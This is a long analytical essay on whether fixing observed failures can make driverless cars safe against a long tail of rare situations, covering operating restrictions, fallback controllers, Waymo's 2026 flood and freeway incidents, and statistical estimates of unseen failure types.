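Artificial intelligence researchers met a version of this problem long before driverless taxis existed, when they tried to write common sense as sentences in logic. McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), gives the example of a rowboat, which a person can use to cross a river if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to use, yet anyone can still think of another that it leaves out. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

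He illustrates it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When the puzzler rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it, and no finite list of exclusions would rule out every such objection.

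Patches that add rules have the same problem. A car may go when the light turns green, unless somebody is still crossing, an ambulance is coming from the side, or a police officer is holding back traffic. The exceptions have exceptions too. "Stay stopped while a person is holding a stop sign" is a sensible patch for roadworks, but it is wrong when a crossing guard has lowered the sign. Engineers can have the system learn from data instead of writing out all the rules, but then the data must contain an example of each exception, or something close enough to one.

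So that machines could still act sensibly, McCarthy proposed stating the rule with an open exception (the boat can be used "unless something prevents it") and letting the program assume that nothing does, as long as no known fact implies otherwise. If the program learns of a problem, such as a leak, it withdraws its conclusion. People need some such assumption to decide to get into a boat, and they seem to reason in much the same way.

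That assumption is the weak point for safety, though, because a program that assumes all is well until it has evidence to the contrary will be wrong whenever it misses or misunderstands that evidence. McCarthy also did not think that probabilities remove the need for such an assumption. People settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of bridges and sea monsters, so they usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

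Because of the qualification problem, a list of exceptions will stay incomplete, but the missing exceptions may not be dangerous, even taken together. Most boating rules leave out sea monsters, for example, and this doesn't make boating less safe. To conclude that a car is unsafe because its list is incomplete, critics must also argue that the missing cases add up to a large share of the risk.

### People meet new situations too

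Human drivers have never had a complete list of situations either. Marron and colleagues open their paper with a television picture from Japan in 2011, in which motorists see a tsunami wave coming, turn around and drive away. Probably none of them had practised this. Koopman gives a more everyday example, in which he saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that Koopman couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have dragged the leash and the dog down the road.

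The objection that people cope with new situations is sound. Marron and colleagues accept it, and believe that a machine can also respond well to something its designers didn't predict. But this ability doesn't come from fixing past mistakes. Koopman slowed down before anything had gone wrong, and he had no earlier dog-leash accident to learn from. If cars could do the same, the endless supply of new situations would matter much less, and so would fixing each mistake afterwards. Koopman doubts that they can do it reliably yet, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations their training didn't cover.

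A related objection is that one general skill can handle countless cases. In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one reader argues that an AI system that generalises well would also handle rare situations well, or would at least learn as it met them. Another points out that human drivers avoid hitting things even when they can't tell what those things are. In Koopman's example, a skill like this reduces thousands of types of surprise to one.

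The idea is right, but developers still have to find out whether a system has learned the general skill or only something that resembles it in familiar scenes. Some recent driving models describe a scene in words and reason about it before they act, which should help with unfamiliar events. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that such models don't reliably follow their own reasoning when they drive. Its data set contains a thousand nine-second scenes, many showing accidents, road closures or bad weather. Models are changing quickly, so this finding is a better guide to what developers should check than to what machines will be able to do. Some skills also leave the hardest part of a situation unsolved. A car that always stops for stop signs will stop for both of Koopman's, but it still has to work out when to go.

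### Is the tail really heavy?

Koopman's calculation shows what would follow if real roads had a heavy tail, but it doesn't show that they do, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He put a question mark in the title of the next slide, "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The summary of his position paper in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, states only that such a distribution "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he expected edge cases to follow a heavy-tailed pattern, but he considered it only a possibility that the tail is too heavy for engineers to catch enough of them.

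Other writers often assume that new situations never run out. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on turning dashcam videos into driving simulations, describes road situations as heavy-tailed even within a fixed operational design domain. Each extra hour of driving yields mostly common scenes, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect. The paper's example is roadworks, which can combine unusual objects, lanes that don't match the map, and workers who direct traffic by hand. The example makes the claim believable, but it can't show how much of the total risk lies in cases nobody has seen.

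The available measurements mostly don't show how many kinds of surprise there are. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds heavy tails in recordings of both human-driven and automated vehicles. These tails describe how often vehicles behave in extreme ways, which doesn't determine the number of kinds of surprise. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo data set of difficult scenes, comes closer. An automated search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the driving it covered, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Roughly 0.03% of the driving therefore qualified as rare and challenging, but that share doesn't show how many kinds of difficulty those miles contained.

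A reader of the LessWrong essay objects that many failures may be possible without being likely. Waymo's crash record gives this some support. On the surface streets the company analysed, surprises, whether new or seen before, caused serious injuries no more than about once per 90 million miles, though that figure rests on only about three crashes.

A heavy tail would limit how much patching can improve a fleet's safety, but it wouldn't determine how safe the fleet was at the start. If all of Waymo's serious crashes came from a tail like that of Koopman's second fleet, years of repairs would barely change the rate of serious crashes, but that rate would still be about one-twentieth of the human rate on the same streets.

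## The case for restricting operation and preparing for surprise

Steady repair does not work against a heavy tail because engineers have to see each kind of surprise before they can fix it. Some safety researchers accept that nobody will ever list all the surprises, so they work instead on reducing how often the system meets one and improving how it responds.

Restricting operation and preparing for surprise can make a fleet safer without engineers having to identify each type of surprise. Koopman's second imaginary fleet, which faces 100,000 types, improved its failure rate by only 1% after a billion miles of perfect repairs. Suppose instead that half its surprises happen in storms, which account for few of its miles, and that the company keeps its cars off the road in storms. Suppose also that in nine out of ten of the remaining surprises, the car notices something is wrong and stops without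 harm. The fleet would then have an unsafe surprise about once every 20 million miles instead of once every million.

Those percentages are invented. The difficulty is in getting a real system anywhere near them.

### Keeping the system out of trouble

The most direct method is to narrow the operational design domain. A company first writes down the conditions its system can handle. Waymo, for example, attached a statement and a map of the domain approved by California's Department of Motor Vehicles to a filing with the state's utilities regulator.

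The company then needs a way to check whether those conditions hold at a given moment. Location is fairly easy to check because a car can compare its position with the map, but weather is harder. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions, and may pause service when rain is intense or flash flooding is possible. The company also has to decide what its cars do when a condition stops holding, such as staying in the depot, taking another route or ending a trip early.

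People outside the company running the vehicles can also restrict where they operate. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let officials close an area to driverless vehicles during a public safety incident. Vehicles already inside must leave, and no others may enter. This can work even if the vehicles don't recognise a hazard such as a fire or a gas leak, but someone else has to recognise it.

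Unlike most other patches, restricting operation prevents problems that nobody has identified as well as known ones. A car kept in a depot during a storm avoids the flooded underpass, the fallen power line and any other hazard the storm might create on the road.

### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

Surprises also happen on ordinary streets in good weather, so the car needs a way to detect situations that its training didn't prepare it for. Engineers call this novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection.

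The simplest detector uses scores that the driving software already produces. A neural network that classifies objects gives each possible label a score, and the detector raises an alarm if even the highest score is low. But networks can give high scores to things unlike anything in their training data, which is the overconfidence Koopman warns about.

Another method uses the network to convert each scene into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. The detector raises an alarm if a new scene's numbers are more than a set distance from those of the nearest training scenes. Engineers can also train several networks separately on the same task. The networks should mostly agree about familiar scenes, so disagreement is a warning that a scene may be unfamiliar.

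Every detector has to trade missed surprises against false alarms. Suppose a fleet of cars drives 100,000 miles a day and meets a dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles, or ten a day. If its detector catches nine of the ten and gives a false alarm every 1,000 miles, the fleet gets nine useful alarms and about 100 false ones each day, and misses one surprise. Engineers could lower the detector's threshold to catch the tenth surprise, but the false alarms would multiply, and each may stop a car in traffic.

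How unfamiliar a scene looks is also an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. A bus covered in a new advertisement may look very unlike the training data, but the car should still treat it as a bus. Conversely, everything is familiar in Koopman's example of a road worker with a portable stop sign, so a distance measure may not flag the danger. Testing the detector also brings back the original problem, because engineers can only test it on unfamiliar scenes that somebody has thought to collect.

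Detection is also no use without a suitable response. The San Antonio car detected the water and drove on.

### Having somewhere safe to go

A car that can't or shouldn't finish its trip usually responds by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it can wait. It might slow down, turn on its hazard lights and look for a shoulder or a parking space. If it can't reach one, it might stop in its lane. Other machines have fewer options. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't just stop.

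In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, objects that the usual definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard for how safe the stopping place must be. Without that standard, a company can count almost any stop as a success. Smith says that a car which pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at a lower level of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for help.

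### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds a fallback into the control software. A complex controller does the normal work and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A simple controller, which engineers have verified for a limited job such as stopping a car, runs beside it. Many times a second, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if it took over after the complex controller's next command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

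Braking gives an easy example. A car travelling at speed v, which takes t seconds to switch controllers and then slows at a constant rate a, needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 40 miles per hour, v is about 17.9 metres per second. If switching takes half a second and the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 36 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore let the complex controller drive at that speed as long as more than 36 metres of road ahead are clear.

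The monitor can stop the car without identifying what is blocking the road, whether it is a fallen tree, a sofa or an object that didn't exist when the engineers wrote the software. The strongest argument for Simplex is that a proof about one small controller can cover situations that nobody has listed.

The proof still depends on its assumptions. On a wet road the car might slow at only half that rate and need about 62 metres, so a monitor designed for dry roads would switch much too late. The monitor also relies on sensors to identify which road is clear. If they misclassify deep water as a wet surface, the simple controller never takes over. At San Antonio, where the sensors did detect possible deep water, a monitor would have helped only if its designers had counted such water as an obstacle.

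### Asking a person

People are better at improvising than autonomous systems are, so robotaxi companies employ remote assistants. Koopman believes that robotaxis in general use still need them. He gives four conditions for remote help to work.

The car must know when to ask a remote assistant for help, a problem he considers far from solved. If the car is confidently wrong, it won't ask. When it does ask, the assistant must understand the scene, and a live view may not be enough. It may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

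The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer while traffic keeps moving, and company policy may forbid the assistant from moving the car remotely. The company also has to limit the assistant's mistakes through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often cannot catch them.

All four conditions must hold at once. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 81% of the time.

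Remote assistants are also most likely to fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose a thousand cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes to resolve. Six assistants can handle 180 requests an hour, more than the 100 that arrive. If a storm makes requests five times as frequent, 500 arrive each hour and the queue grows by 320 an hour. Waymo described a similar backlog after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Smith points out that stopped robotaxis can also block one another, so assistants may have to free them in a particular order.

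### Two standards for planning around surprise

Companies can use two industry standards to organise these measures. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when no part has broken. Under it, developers sort driving scenarios into four groups, and Waymo's encounters with floods provide some examples.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A shallow puddle that the car crosses safely | A flooded fast road, once the San Antonio accident had happened |
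| Unknown | An odd vehicle that nobody planned for but the car passes safely | A situation nobody has thought of in which the car would fail |

Developers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, testing and monitoring in the field, and can then treat those they find. They release the system when they can argue that the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. This process uses both repair and restriction, but only restriction can reduce exposure to a scenario that nobody has found yet.

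UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case covering the whole autonomous product and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test whether the claims in the safety case remain true in use. For example, a safety case for Waymo's flood limits might include the claim that weather alerts arrive before its cars reach floodwater. A good indicator would be the number of times a car reaches floodwater before any alert. Even one such encounter would cast doubt on the claim, whether or not the car was damaged.

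This lets the company check an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden. It works only for assumptions somebody has written down, so the indicators can show no problem even when the safety case omits the assumption that fails.

### Floods as a test

The imagined indicator would have been useful in 2026. On 20 April, the day of the San Antonio accident, Waymo set interim limits that it told NHTSA covered all 3,791 affected cars. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

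On 20 May, a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo got stuck for roughly an hour (Quartz, 2026). According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and none of Waymo's other triggers had taken effect. Debris had clogged the city's storm drains, so the flooding depended on more than rainfall. AccuWeather describes a journalist whose Waymo drove through flooded roads several times that day before leaving her stranded.

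Waymo had a sensible rule for avoiding floods, but the signals that should have activated it came too late. Any restriction that depends on changing conditions has this weakness. Using the car's own sensors as a backup helps, but the same weather can impair them. Waymo (2022) explained that wet roads create reflections in camera images, fog and rain can alter sensor data, and droplets, dirt and ice cause further problems.

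Waymo responded with a much broader restriction. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that San Antonio was already closed to passengers. Waymo soon halted service in a sixth city, Nashville. *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope and Salazar, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were driving themselves again in San Antonio by the time of the recall, but without passengers. Passenger service resumed there in September. By then Waymo had adjusted its weather alerts to react faster, according to CultureMap San Antonio.

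A storm in San Francisco on 18 November tested the new arrangements. The city centre received 58.7 millimetres of rain that day, close to the average for all of November. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but it didn't stop the whole service until after 11 a.m. The mayor said that at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. Remote staff took half an hour to move one of them, with a passenger on board, into the right-hand lane.

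When more storms approached five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

Waymo learned where to set its operating limits partly by getting them wrong. In April it excluded certain roads at certain times, in May it suspended service in whole cities, and by late November it was taking its cars off the streets before a forecast storm. This is still fly-fix-fly, applied to the restrictions instead of the driving. Restrictions may be easier to correct than driving, because a company can always make them cover a larger area and start earlier, but each expansion further reduces service.

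### Freeway construction zones as a test

Waymo's trouble with roadworks and floods began in the same month. In its filing for recall 26E035, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had entered planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The cars had driven past ramp closure signs that they failed to recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

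On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo blamed poor recognition, misplaced priorities or both. The next day, the company again restricted freeway driving, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, but it also added safeguards for when recognition fails. A car now slows down if it detects that it may already be in a construction zone, and Waymo made more remote help available for cars that enter one. Neither safeguard requires engineers to know in advance why a car will fail to recognize a zone.

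Even after the update, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The agency said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had crashed in the Route 101 incident, but it suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

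Three cars in November is fewer than the 13 entries Waymo described for April and May, but nobody can tell whether the risk per mile fell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

The freeway ban is a more reliable restriction than the flood limits were, because a car needs only a map to stay off freeways but needs timely weather information to avoid floods. While the ban lasts, it removes all of the risk from freeway construction zones. It does not make the cars better at recognising those zones, so the risk can return when the ban ends.

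Waymo could instead have its cars avoid only construction zones, which would preserve more of the service. It would then need a current list of closures, because crews keep setting up new ones on roads that were clear when they were approved. Storm drains also clog and crowds gather on approved streets, so restricting where a car drives does not keep conditions there from changing.

### When stopping is the hazard

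Stopping as a precaution can cause problems. On the morning of the San Francisco storm, water spouted from manhole covers on Oak Street and flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A car can also stop unnecessarily. Traffic Technology Today reports that in early May a Waymo stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers passed it in the next lane without difficulty.

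The danger grows when a whole fleet runs the same software, because all the cars can respond to an event in the same way, whereas human drivers rarely all give up at the same moment. In April 2026, at least a hundred taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Stopping can still be the better policy. In the fleet described earlier, the detector catches nine dangerous surprises a day and gives 100 false alarms. If one unnecessary stop in 10,000 causes a crash, the false alarms cause a crash about every 100 days. But if even one in a hundred of the surprises would otherwise have ended in a crash, the detector prevents one about every 11 days, so stopping prevents more crashes than it causes. Stopping is harder to justify on a freeway, where a stationary car is far more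 dangerous, or where a stopped car blocks an ambulance. Engineers therefore have to count the harm from stopping when they judge a fallback, even if the car is undamaged.

### What a narrow domain costs

Keeping every vehicle in the depot would prevent crashes, but nobody could use the service. Waymo lost business because of its restrictions. Passengers in San Antonio had no service for about five months. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that five of the company's 13 operating areas had freeway driving before the pause. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that without freeways, trips in a state like California can take different routes, last longer and cost more compared with a rival such as Lyft.

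Smith called the flood pause responsible in the short term. But he told Transport Topics that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, because the rest of the world does.

Restricting operation may also make people less safe. A person who can't get a robotaxi in heavy rain may drive instead, which would usually increase the risk, since Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on surface streets than human drivers do. Waymo's cars could be more dangerous than human drivers in floods, but the published averages don't show whether they are. A restriction makes the most sense where the system is less safe than whatever people would use instead.

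Restrictions can also slow repair. Smith expects Waymo to need more data from floods, and probably a lot of supervised driving to collect it, but a fleet that avoids floods collects very little. Companies can reduce this problem by running the system where a failure would do less harm. Waymo ran its San Antonio cars without passengers before reopening the service, and during the freeway suspension it continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

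A parcel robot can do its job while staying behind its fence permanently, but a robotaxi company earns more by serving more places, and Waymo has treated most of its restrictions as temporary. Koopman expects edge cases to cause more trouble as companies put more cars in more cities. Each time a company lifts a restriction, it again exposes the public to every problem the restriction prevented, including ones its engineers have never seen.

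## How much risk lies in situations not yet seen

Whether a company can safely lift a restriction on an autonomous system depends partly on what share of the system's failures come from types its engineers have not yet seen. Fixing every known type would remove 99% of failures if that share were 1%, but only 1% of them if it were 99%. People who defend fixing mistakes as they are observed and people who oppose it first disagree about the size of this share. Nobody can look it up, but it is a fact about a particular system in a particular place, so data could in principle settle the disagreement.

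### Counting the types that appear once

A record of past failures contains a clue to the types still missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to use such clues while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ n₁ / n

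Here n is the number of failures in the record, and n₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once.

If each recorded failure were written on a card and the cards were shuffled and dealt one by one, the last card would show a new type only if that type appeared once in the pack. The chance of that is n₁/n. If conditions stay the same, the next failure on the road should behave much like the last card, so the estimate doesn't require knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

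Koopman's two imaginary fleets each have about 1,000 failures in a billion test miles. Suppose engineers don't change the software during the test. In the fleet with 100 types of failure, each type turns up about ten times and very probably none turns up only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure is a new type is close to zero. In the fleet with 100,000 types, about 990 types turn up once and five turn up twice, so the estimated chance is 990/1,000, or 99%. Someone who knew only that a fleet had failed 1,000 times in a billion miles could argue either that the next failure would almost certainly be new or that it would almost certainly not be.

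The same count gives the failure rate that would remain if engineers fixed every recorded type of failure. The fleet fails n times in T miles, and a share n₁/n of those failures would still occur after the repairs, so the remaining rate is n₁/T. For the second fleet, that is 990 failures per billion miles, barely lower than before.

Some types of failure may be missing from the record even when the estimate is zero. Rare types that together cause 0.3% of failures have about a 5% chance of not appearing in a record of 1,000 failures. Even for the first fleet, unseen types could therefore still cause about three failures per billion miles.

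Ecologists ask a similar question about species. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two. If n₁ is the number of types seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on, doubling the effort should turn up about n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … new types. For the second fleet this is about 985, almost as many new types in a second billion miles as in the first.

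Repairing the system during the count distorts the estimate. If engineers fix each type of failure perfectly the first time it appears, no type can appear twice, and the estimate is 100% regardless of the true figure. A company has to count failures on one unchanged version of its software, or keep counting how often its cars meet each situation after engineers have fixed the failure. It could also replay later recordings through the old version, though a recording can't show how traffic would have reacted to that version's mistakes.

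### A worst case for the faults that remain

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield start from the number of faults instead of a record of failures. They assume that each fault causes failures at its own steady rate, that engineers remove it perfectly after the first failure it causes, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others.

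Consider a fault that causes λ failures per mile. The chance that it stays hidden for T miles is e^(−λT), and it can do harm later only if it stays hidden. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T miles is therefore

λe^(−λT)

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare one is probably still there, but it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies between these extremes. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. So the worst fault is one that would cause, on average, a single failure in the distance driven. It contributes 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. The remaining failure rate from N faults is therefore at most

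N / (eT)

If the fleet starts with 100 faults and drives a billion miles, it will then fail on average no more than once per 27 million miles. If it began at one failure per million miles, the company can claim at least a 27-fold improvement without knowing how often any of the faults occurred.

With 100,000 faults, the bound is one failure per 27,000 miles. But Koopman's second fleet failed only once per million miles before any repairs, so the bound is about 37 times worse than the fleet's starting rate. The formula assumes that every fault has the rate that leaves the most risk after the distance driven, which here is one failure per billion miles. A hundred thousand such faults would have made the fleet fail every 10,000 miles from the start. The bound doesn't improve on the fleet's starting rate until the cars have driven about 37 billion miles.

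Bishop and Bloomfield also give a tighter version that uses the measured starting rate. Under that version, the worst case for the second fleet is that all 100,000 faults are equally frequent, as Koopman assumed. If some were more common than others, repair would do better than his 1%. With only 100 faults and a billion miles, assuming equal frequencies is optimistic, because unequal ones would probably leave a few very rare faults in the software.

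The theory fits some real data fairly well. One experiment used three versions of a program with 31 faults in total. Most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required, and the only one that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced. For telephone exchange equipment that at first failed about once a day, the tighter version of the theory predicted failure rates to within a factor of three, down to about one failure a year.

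Using the bound requires an estimate of N. For ordinary software, engineers can estimate N roughly from the length of the code and the number of faults in similar programs. It isn't clear what they should count in a driving system that learned its behaviour from examples.

### What IBM's customers reported

In 1984, Edward Adams published the best-known data on how much failure rates vary between faults. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), Adams analysed design errors that IBM's customers reported in nine products between 1975 and 1980. He treated each fault as causing failures at random, at its own average rate, and estimated the share of faults in each of eight classes, from those that rarely caused failures to those that often did.

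In *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) averaged his figures over the nine products and calculated how much each class contributed to the failures a typical customer would see.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
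| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two most frequent classes contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The two rarest contain 61.6% of the faults and cause 2.9% of the failures. All nine products have nearly the same pattern.

The times are for one customer's use. If each of 5,000 customers would encounter a fault once in 5,000 years on average, one of them would encounter it about once a year, so even a fault this rare can be recorded.

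The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. In Cobb and Mills's calculation, the rarest third of the faults causes less than 1% of the failures. Ladkin, however, notes that a third of the reports concerned the rarest faults, and concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures.

Adams wanted to know when customers should install a fix for a problem they haven't had yet. Installing fixes takes work, and a fix can contain a new error. He found that most of the benefit comes from removing a relatively small number of frequent defects, which customers find early in a product's life. For most defects found after the code has had some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to install a fix only after having the problem.

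That advice is much less suitable for a robotaxi company than for a customer who can tolerate one more failure. A fault that each car encounters once in 5,000 years will occur about once a year in a fleet of 5,000 cars, and the first failure may injure someone.

A calculation from the table shows that Adams's figures support both sides. It assumes that engineers perfectly remove each fault the first time any customer encounters it.

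| Use by all customers combined | Share of faults left | Share of the original failure rate left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 97% | 50% |
| 50 years | 87% | 18% |
| 500 years | 58% | 4% |
| 5,000 years | 13% | 0.4% |

One argument for steady repair is that the failure rate halves after engineers remove only 3% of the faults. It falls to about one twenty-fifth after 500 years of combined use, which a thousand customers would reach in six months. More than half the faults remain by then, but they do little harm. Cobb and Mills took these figures as a reason to test software the way customers use it. They calculated that this raises the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as trying to test every path through a program, though they were promoting a development method that relied on testing based on customer use.

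One objection is that each further gain takes far more use than the last. Going from 50 years of use to 500 removes only 14% of the original failure rate. The steep fall in the last row also depends on the table having no class of faults rarer than once in 5,000 years. The study began with errors that customers had reported, so it provides the least evidence about faults too rare for anyone to have reported.

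IBM's software had a great many rare faults, but on these figures they didn't form a heavy tail, because together they accounted for only a small part of the risk. To apply the opposing view to driving, critics have to show that rare situations on the road together account for a much larger share of the risk than the rare faults in these products did.

### The pattern in other programs

The failure rates of faults vary widely in other software too. *Software reliability* describes an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs to measure the rate of each error. The report rejects many popular models because the rates differed so much. Each correction lowered the overall failure rate by roughly the same percentage, whereas in the Jelinski–Moranda model each correction lowers it by the same absolute amount.

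The earlier example with infinitely many problems, each causing half as many failures as the one before, follows the same pattern. A fleet with those problems that starts at one failure per million miles would, after a billion miles of perfect repairs, fail about once per 690 million miles. From then on, doubling the distance would roughly halve the failure rate. The Bishop–Bloomfield bound is useless here because N is infinite, but repair still works because the more common problems have been fixed, the much rarer ones together cause very few failures, and only a few problems at a time have rates close to one failure in the distance driven.

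Bishop and Bloomfield later tried to make their bound less pessimistic in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, which builds on others' research suggesting that the logarithms of these rates follow a bell curve.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives less encouraging figures for a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 6,380 seconds, and Littlewood's model estimated an average of 289 seconds until the next failure. By the 130th failure, they had run it for 74,364 seconds, and the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds. The system had been tested for nearly 12 times as long but was less than four times as reliable.

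The testing time was then about 70 times the average time to the next failure. Under the Bishop–Bloomfield assumptions, that ratio can't exceed N/e, so the program must have started with roughly 190 faults or more. At least 60 probably remained after 130 failures and repairs.

Littlewood saw diminishing returns in all the data sets his research centre had analysed. He also describes a system in operation whose failure rate was levelling off. He says it wasn't clear whether the rate would keep falling towards zero or settle where the benefit of successful repairs balances the harm from new faults.

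### What driverless fleets have published

No public data series settles the question for driverless cars. The Good–Turing estimate would require a list of failures from one software version in one area, sorted into types by a fixed rule, with a count of the types that appear only once.

Crash reports to NHTSA leave out most failures that end without a crash, and the regulator doesn't sort the reports by the fault that caused each crash. California's disengagement reports cover occasions when a test driver took over or the software gave up control. Each company describes the causes in its own words, so two companies can describe the same kind of failure differently. The software also changes during the year. A company that keeps its own failure logs could privately count its failures of each kind.

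Companies also find many failures in simulation and on closed tracks, but a count of failures found before release can mislead. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a case study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later caused almost no trouble in use. The testers may have examined those modules thoroughly and neglected the others, but Fenton and Neil couldn't check this because they had no data on how much testing each module received. Simulation has a similar weakness. Because a simulator's makers choose how often each situation appears, the share of new types in simulated driving may differ greatly from the share on the road.

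### Which failures count as the same

Even with a complete log, someone has to decide which failures belong to the same type. Waymo's San Antonio flood incident and the 13 entries into freeway construction zones that it reported for April and May 2026 make 14 in total. That is far too few for a serious estimate, but enough to show how much an estimate depends on how the failures are sorted.

| How to sort the 14 incidents | Types | Types that appear once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
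|---|---|---|---|
| All are cases of driving somewhere the car should have avoided | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| By hazard (flood or roadworks) | 2 | 1 | 7% |
| By hazard and date | 4 | 2 | 14% |
| Every incident is its own type | 14 | 14 | 100% |

All of these descriptions are true, so a company that wants to reassure the public can choose broad types, and a critic can choose narrow ones.

When judging repair, it is most useful to group failures that the same fix would have prevented. But nobody can confidently sort failures this way until engineers have built the fix and tried it on the other incidents. A company could at least write down its sorting rule before looking at the results and have two people apply it separately. If they disagree about many incidents, the estimate doesn't mean much.

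Incidents caused by the same event also distort the count, because the Good–Turing estimate treats each failure as a separate draw. If several of the five Waymos that entered construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April met the same closure, those cars provide little more evidence than one would.

### Rare failures and severe ones

Very rare types of situation add up to a large risk only if there are very many of them. If each type occurs less than once per 100 billion miles, it would take more than 10,000 types to cause one failure per 10 million miles. Critics can't assume there are that many just because they can keep inventing strange situations.

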